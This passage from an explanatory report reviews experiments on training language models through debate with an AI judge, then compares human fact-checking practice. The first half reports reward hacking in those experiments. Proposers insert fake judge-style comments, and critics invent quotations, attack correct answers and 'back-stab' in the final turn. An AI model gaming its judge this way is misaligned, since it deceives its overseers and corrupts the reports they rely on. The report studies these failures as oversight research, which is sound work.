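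Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. At a rating gap of 400 points, debate is estimated to do less than two percentage points better than a coin toss, and its advantage shrinks further as the gap widens. These estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the models' ratings, and they assume that the debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating to deceive the judge.

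## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way of training models, but most of the judged debates described so far used existing models that were simply told to argue. Training changes the debaters, making them more likely to do whatever wins.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task has a known answer, a program can score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Otherwise, developers can have another model judge each attempt and use its verdict as the score. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

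Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to win debates about short stories, and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. The judge could see only the parts of the stories that the debaters quoted. Newer experiments use mathematics problems, where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

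### Why do a judge's steady errors become targets?

A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but steady errors don't. Suppose a judge approves 20 per cent of wrong solutions, but 50 per cent of those that end with "I have verified every step". That sentence raises the average score of wrong solutions to any problem, so training makes it more common. This is *judge exploitation*, which means winning a judge's approval through its errors instead of through a correct answer. (Most papers call it "judge hacking", a form of "reward hacking".)

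Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics, using the models' own verdicts on their answers as the reward. The share of answers the models passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Zhou argues that a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks, which is easier to improve than its correctness.

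A judge can accept a wrong answer that contains no obvious trick. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a maths problem about the total number of pictures drawn by three people. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge almost five times the model's size accepted the answer.

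### Does a critic protect the judge?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and never saw the correct answers. It could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems itself, slightly more than the other model at the start, but that model soon overtook it. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

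- Alone: the model proposes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- Debate: the same model, in a second role as critic, also writes a critique, and the judge reads both.
- Answer checking: a program compares the final answer with the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the judge's random errors, but not the errors it makes consistently.

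When the model trained alone or with a critic, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure how well the model and the judge were doing. For the judge, they calculated the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *a* correct and *b* wrong solutions, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

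(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

In the following invented example, the model solves 70 of 100 problems both early and late in training.

| | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 68 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Someone who saw only the reward would think the model had improved a great deal.

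When the real model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell. Accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 72.63 |
| Debate | 74.74 |
| Answer checking | 77.30 |

Debate gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, closing about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this less important than the steadier accuracy. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

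The small gain in peak accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The researchers put the chance that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Slower training may have delayed some of the judge exploitation.

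The habits that the proposer learned when trained without a critic leave little doubt that it was exploiting the judge. It began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

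### Why did the critic need a word limit?

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. The judge favoured longer text, much as padded arguments seemed to sway some human judges of the detective stories. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. This is to be expected, because when the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward and the proposer has little to learn from.

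The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them.

The word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, and the judge could then approve a flawed solution. In the burglary example, 150 words are plenty to quote the note in the police table. They may be too few to also show that the three supporting sources all rely on one press release and that a fall in burglary is weak evidence about other crimes.

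Training weakened the effect of the critic's instructions. The standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic received no reward when all eight votes accepted a solution, and late in training it rarely confirmed one. It ended up with the same mix of real objections and quibbles as a critic whose prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution.

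When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, because correct answers still earned more reward. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because they use it only during training. Afterwards, they keep the proposer's first answer and discard everything else. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of the truth, though they admit that its capital letters and talk of "irrefutable" flaws fall short of that ideal. A fact-checking system that shows people the whole debate, as ED2D does, would also show them such a critic's false objections.

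Rewarding the critic for the truth instead of for winning is not a simple solution either. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

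### Does another round help a weaker judge?

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. They then trained the proposer without a critique, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal. Training with a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts closest to the truth and produced the most accurate proposer, while training without a critique did worst. With a rebuttal, the proposer trained with the weak judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

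A rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals rarely changed the verdicts of capable judges. The extra round may therefore help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer for itself.

In the debates that produced this improvement, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

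### How can accuracy rise while the judge gets worse?

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. With a weak judge, training through debate made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic, but less accurate than training with answer checking. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

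The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling a correct answer incomplete as a proof. In debates where it spoke twice, it agreed in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then said it was incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call the first strategy a "spurious critique" and the second a "back-stab".

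Accuracy could still rise because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and half of the attempts are correct. The average reward is then 0.125. Correct solutions score 0.075 above that on average and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training favours correct solutions even though the judge rejects most of them. But a fact-checking system that published this judge's verdicts would be wrong about most of the correct solutions.

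The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original Qwen model |
| Problems | Harder, with clear room to improve | Easier, from the MATH collection |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words per critique | 768 tokens per turn |
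| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer when there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Runs | Three alone, four with debate | One for each method |
| Effect on the judge | Verdicts stayed accurate for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to shorten its reasoning. The length limit could matter just as much, since 768 tokens leave room for several hundred words of criticism. Each team varied a few of these features, such as the word limit or the judge, but neither tested which one explains the difference between their results.

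Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which always reward the critic for getting a solution rejected and give it the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They also warn that they ran each method only once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic.

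It isn't clear that the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each programming problem and selecting those that did best with the judge. Stronger selection made the solutions more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could be due to chance, and the study used just ten problems. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic.

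### Would a better judge or a jury help?

If training targets a judge's errors, a judge that makes fewer of them should hold up better. Wang tested this without a critic, training two small Qwen models on school mathematics in 12 pairings of model and judge. No pairing raised the model's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the judges accepted more and more answers. Training the larger model on correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. (The smaller model made no clear gain even then.)

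Wang tested whether the speed at which a model in training learns to exploit a judge depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the model. Wang measured speed by how soon the judge lost half of its initial resistance to wrong answers. For example, a judge that at first accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers reaches that point when it accepts 60 per cent. In one planned comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters had a slightly larger lead over its model than a judge with 7 billion had over another model, but the smaller judge reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner. Later in training, the smaller judge accepted 86 per cent of wrong answers and the larger one 54 per cent.

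Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also tended to be less deeply fooled after it. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the debater. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the debater, so the results provide little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger debater.

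Another option is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026).

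A jury that decides by majority vote can be wrong more often than a single juror if an argument fools each member more than half the time. Training debaters to persuade the jury would also favour arguments that fool most of the jurors at once. A diverse jury leaves fewer such arguments but may not eliminate them. The results from Carro and colleagues' panels don't show whether it would, because nobody had trained the debaters to persuade those panels.

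### What can mathematics show about disputed claims?

On math problems, researchers can tell during training whether models are exploiting the judge, because they can compare its verdicts with answers the judge never sees. For a new claim about crime, there may be no such answer, so rising rewards would look like progress even if the models were exploiting the judge.

A capable judge can also check the debaters' arguments in mathematics by solving the problem itself. It can't work out last year's burglary figures by reasoning, so it depends much more on the documents and on which passages the debaters quote. Kenton and colleagues caution that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

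Objections about wording can matter more in fact-checking than in mathematics. The Gemini critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which seldom matters in a competition problem with one intended answer. But the objection that "crime" in the press release means only burglary is also about wording, and it decides the verdict. A judge that learned to ignore quibbles about wording might ignore that objection too.

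These experiments also score only the final answer, so a proposer can earn full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning is faulty. A fact-check needs a sound justification as well, because readers use the justification to decide whether to believe the verdict.

A closer test would train debaters on claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed, using the published verdicts only to track the judge's errors. Those verdicts would be less reliable than answers to mathematics problems, because people often disagree about them. In a collection like AVeriTeC, a model could also seem to improve just by answering *refuted* more often. For tasks with no known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the missing answers. Comparing the judge with the stronger model could reveal errors that only the judge makes, but not errors that both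 share.

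## How does human fact-checking handle the same problems?

Professional fact-checkers seldom settle a claim by arguing about it. One person investigates the claim and writes a draft, and colleagues then review it.

### From a claim to a published verdict

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies fact-checking organisations around the world. According to IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria. The code and the methods that individual organisations publish describe much the same procedure:

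1. The organisation chooses a claim. Full Fact, a British charity, gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, according to Full Fact's *How we fact check*. Snopes follows what its readers ask about and search for.
2. A fact-checker works out exactly what the claim means, including any assumption behind it.
3. The fact-checker asks whoever made the claim for evidence. If no reply comes in time, the check can go ahead without one.
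4. The fact-checker looks for primary sources, such as original data or a full transcript, and consults experts where necessary.
5. The draft sets out the evidence for the claim and the evidence against it.
6. At least one other person reviews the draft. At Full Fact this is another researcher, and the director may also read politically sensitive pieces.
7. The organisation publishes the article with its sources, so that readers can repeat the work.
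8. If the article turns out to be wrong, the organisation corrects it openly. Snopes records every change of rating in a box at the foot of the article.

Several of these rules would help with the burglary claim. Full Fact prefers data tables to press releases, so its researcher would look for the police table that only agent E opened. Asking the city's press office for its source might lead to the same table.

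A rule about the number of sources should specify whether they must be independent. The IFCN code requires more than one named source for each key element of a claim. A press release and a newspaper report that copied it would arguably meet that requirement. The French news agency AFP has a stricter rule in *How we work*, which requires two *independent* sources for the central claim.

AFP also doesn't publish a fact-check if it can't find strong evidence. A model tested on a benchmark like AVeriTeC has to label every claim, so its score includes hard cases that AFP might have dropped.

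Published methods describe how fact-checkers intend to work, but it is harder to find out how they actually work. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) was planned as a study that would watch fact-checkers at work, but the pandemic limited it to eight interviews. The IFCN's assessors do look at published articles. In *AFP fact checking* (2023), Bigot found that AFP's French and English sections met the IFCN's code. This is evidence that AFP follows its procedure, but it doesn't measure how often AFP's verdicts are right.

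### How do PolitiFact's editors vote?

At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, editors who did not research a claim decide its rating. The six-point scale runs from True to False, with Pants on Fire for the worst falsehoods. A reporter researches the claim, writes the article and recommends a rating. PolitiFact says that, after the article is edited, at least three editors review it and decide the rating. In an interview with the American Press Institute, PolitiFact described this step as a vote among three editors.

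This differs from the majority vote in earlier sections, where no agent sees another's answer. The editors all read the same draft and know which rating the reporter recommends. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007) describes how, in PolitiFact's early days, two or three editors or senior reporters read the draft and then agreed on a rating by phone.

The panel can therefore correct a reporter who has weighed the evidence badly, but it is less likely to notice evidence that the reporter left out. If the draft on the burglary claim didn't mention the note in the police table, all three editors could miss it. Hiding the recommended rating would make their votes more independent, though the votes would still depend on the reporter's research.

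### How do fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source?

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten professional fact-checkers with ten historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Each participant thought aloud while working through six tasks on live websites. They could leave a site and search elsewhere at any time.

One task used articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. Its website looks official. Participants had up to five minutes with each site to judge how trustworthy it was. They scored 2 points for a specific and correct description, 1 for a vague one and 0 for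 a wrong one.

| Group | People | Average score, College | Average score, Academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 25 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by its appearance and content, which Wineburg and McGrew call reading vertically. The fact-checkers read *laterally*, leaving the site almost at once to see what others had written about the organisation behind it. One searched for the College's name after eight seconds on its page. He read its Wikipedia entry, which described the College's origins and linked to newspaper and campaign reports about it, and returned to the article after a minute and 20 seconds.

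The difference in scores is very large, but the study can't show that lateral reading caused all of it. The fact-checkers also differed from the other participants in their jobs and experience, and the study didn't randomly assign people to a reading method. The scores measure how well people judged a source, which is only one part of checking a claim.

### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, using statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes an earlier draft in which Lim put their overall agreement at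 0.52, compared with 0.619 for AVeriTeC's annotators on a similar scale.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a program to find claims that both had checked. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 matched one of PolitiFact's. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6 per cent. The researchers then read the other 228 to see why the ratings differed.

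| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The organisations use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Other cases, including checks made at different times | 14 |

Snopes has labels such as Miscaptioned and Scam that PolitiFact's scale lacks, which explains the first row. As an example of the second, both organisations found that members of the US Congress had not given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. In the third row, Snopes had checked whether five people died during the Capitol riot of January 2021, while PolitiFact had checked whether only one did. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction among the 749 claims.

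The two studies differ partly in what they count as disagreement. Suppose one organisation rates the burglary claim False because nobody has shown that total crime fell by 30 per cent, and another rates it Half True because burglary did fall by that much. Lim's method would count this as a disagreement. Lee and colleagues would probably call it a difference in focus, since the organisations agree on the facts and differ only in how they read "crime". Their approach is better for finding out whether fact-checkers contradict each other about the facts. But a reader who sees both ratings still has to work out why they differ. The researchers also already knew that the ratings differed when they looked for explanations.

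The claims also differed. Politicians often choose ambiguous words, while Snopes checks many rumours and pictures that probably have clearer answers. Lee and colleagues also cite Marietta and colleagues (2015), who found that three American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

Finally, Lim's figure allows for agreement by chance, which lowers it a good deal when most claims are false. Suppose two organisations each rate 80 per cent of claims false and 20 per cent true. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of claims (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 85 per cent, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Two organisations can therefore agree on most claims and still get a score like Lim's.

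Disagreement between human fact-checkers affects how to read the accuracy figures for debating models. Snopes and PolitiFact matched on only 74.2 per cent of the claims, even after Lee and colleagues merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True. A model that copied PolitiFact perfectly would lose many points on a test that used Snopes's verdicts, without necessarily getting any facts wrong.

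### Can volunteers do the checking?

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, one volunteer writes a short note that adds context to a post, other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful, and a program decides whether everyone will see it. The program selects notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority isn't enough.

It estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, it assumes that

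expected rating = *h* + *v* × *w*

where *h* is how helpful the note is to people in general, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. The program finds the values that best fit the ratings and shows notes with a high enough *h*. (The full version also allows for raters who are generous or strict with every note.)

In the following invented example, 80 per cent of the raters belong to one camp (*v* = 1) and 20 per cent to the other (*v* = −1).

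| Note | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 10% | 82% | 0.55 |
| Acceptable to both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |

A majority vote would favour the one-sided note, but Community Notes favours the other one because *h* is an average that gives the two camps equal weight, whatever their sizes.

This protects against errors that only one camp makes, but not against errors that both make. Volunteers from both camps might approve a note that cites the press release on crime if none of them had opened the police table. A correct note can also fail because one camp dislikes what it implies.

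Requiring agreement across camps also limits speed and coverage. A note has to wait for ratings, and most proposed notes never appear. In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes while leaving the ratings to people. This can supply more notes sooner, but each one still needs approval from people in different camps.

None of the experiments in earlier sections combined models' verdicts in this way. The method needs raters who regularly disagree, and copies of one model may disagree too little, or too randomly, for the program to find any camps.

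### Investigating a claim or arguing about it

In April 2024, AFP checked a video of military vehicles passing a construction site. The caption identified them as French armoured vehicles in Odesa, Ukraine. AFP's journalists identified the town from a Polish election poster in the video. Colleagues in Warsaw then contacted local officials and people from the election campaign, who supplied a photograph of the exact spot.

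Two debaters given only the video and its caption might have noticed the poster, but they could not have found that photograph by arguing. Debating models mostly work with a fixed set of documents. In DebateCV, the moderator can request another round of debate but not another document. Tool-MAD's agents can search again between rounds, but only in Wikipedia and on the web, while AFP's journalists can call someone or visit the place.

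Human editors can also ask for more evidence. At AFP, editors discuss a proposed check with the journalist and explain what evidence it will need. A judge in a debate between language models usually has to choose between the arguments it is given, even if both sides have missed the relevant document.

An editor is more like the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment than like a debater with an assigned side, because an editor who finds nothing wrong can approve the draft. In that experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from a single criticism. This is some support for a procedure with one draft and one review, although the tasks were programming problems and puzzles rather than fact-checking.

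### Would newsroom practices prevent the models' failures?

A fact-checker who investigates alone has no peers to conform to at first. Conformity becomes a risk at review, when an editor may accept a rating because a trusted colleague recommended it. An organisation could measure this by removing the recommendation from some drafts and comparing editors' decisions with and without it. Agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact can't show whether editors defer in this way.

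The Tribunal from the section on accuracy uses a language model for blind review. Its auditor judges each quotation without knowing what claim it was meant to prove. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was slightly more accurate than a single model, but it often abstained. Becker and colleagues' verifier was a weaker equivalent of an editor, because it had no documents to check the discussion against.

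Fact-checkers guard against agreeing too early by requiring evidence as well as agreement before they publish. AFP's rule would hold back the burglary check until someone found a second source that did not simply repeat the press release. The reasoning is sound, but without comparing checks made with and without the rule, we can't tell how much it improves verdicts.

Tool-MAD's faithfulness check and Wang and colleagues' conformal method also require more than agreement. But neither checks whether several reports have the same origin, and the burglary group went wrong because no one checked this.

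A published list of sources preserves evidence better than a series of messages, because an editor or reader can go back to the original. It doesn't help when the reporter read a fact and left it out as unimportant. Editors who see only the draft then don't know about that fact, like members of a hidden-profile group who haven't heard what another member knows. Some organisations have another person check every line of a story against its sources, but this is better at finding mistakes than omissions.

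Here the experiments on models offer more direct evidence than the newsroom codes do. In HiddenBench, groups of agents did far better when every agent could see the whole group's facts from the start. The newsroom equivalent would be giving editors the reporter's full notes along with the draft. Keeping a list of sources in view through every round of a model debate remains untested.

Lateral reading is the best-supported human defence against persuasive falsehoods, at least for telling a fringe group from a mainstream one. Fact-checkers who use it don't have to find the flaw in a polished argument, which human judges of debates often fail to do. Few of the persuasion experiments on models gave agents a comparable method. Becker and colleagues, for example, warned agents about unreliable information but gave them no way to look up where it came from. The best models in *VeriTaS* could search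 the web, so they may have investigated sources, but the test scored only their verdicts.

Fact-checkers can also publish persuasive errors. The trial that compared ED2D's debates with Snopes articles treated Snopes's verdicts as correct, so it couldn't measure the harm from a mistaken article. Corrections are the main remedy, and under the IFCN code, organisations should try to show them to people who saw the original. Snopes puts updates in a box at the foot of the article, so readers who never return to it won't see them.

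### Where is human fact-checking weaker?

Human fact-checkers can check only a small number of claims. AFP's 126 journalists published 6,855 fact-checks in 2025, about one a week each. The 126 probably include editors, who made up a third of the team in 2023. An organisation with enough computing power could run a system like DebateCV on far more claims than a newsroom could investigate.

Careful checking is also slow. People need time to answer questions, experts may be busy, and an editor has to read the result. Meanwhile the claim can keep spreading.

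Fact-checkers can check so few claims that they have to be selective, and organisations select differently. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65 per cent of Snopes's articles covered claims it rated true or mostly true, compared with 10.95 per cent of PolitiFact's. AFP looks for claims it thinks it can disprove. Full Fact also considers whether it can get a claim corrected and whether the check could form part of its partnership with Facebook's owner, Meta. These are reasonable ways to use limited time, but they make published verdicts a poor guide to how often public figures tell the truth.

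Most claims that human fact-checkers review get no second check. About 94 per cent of the claims that Snopes checked had no match at PolitiFact, so readers usually can't compare the two. A system of models can check every claim several times, although this helps less when the models share errors.

Fact-checking is also expensive, and its funding is under pressure. At the fact-checkers' annual conference in June 2026, the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said that AI-generated summaries and large online platforms were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). If fact-checkers published less, automated systems would also be harder to test, because collections such as AVeriTeC and *VeriTaS* rely on fact-checkers' verdicts to test whether the models are right.
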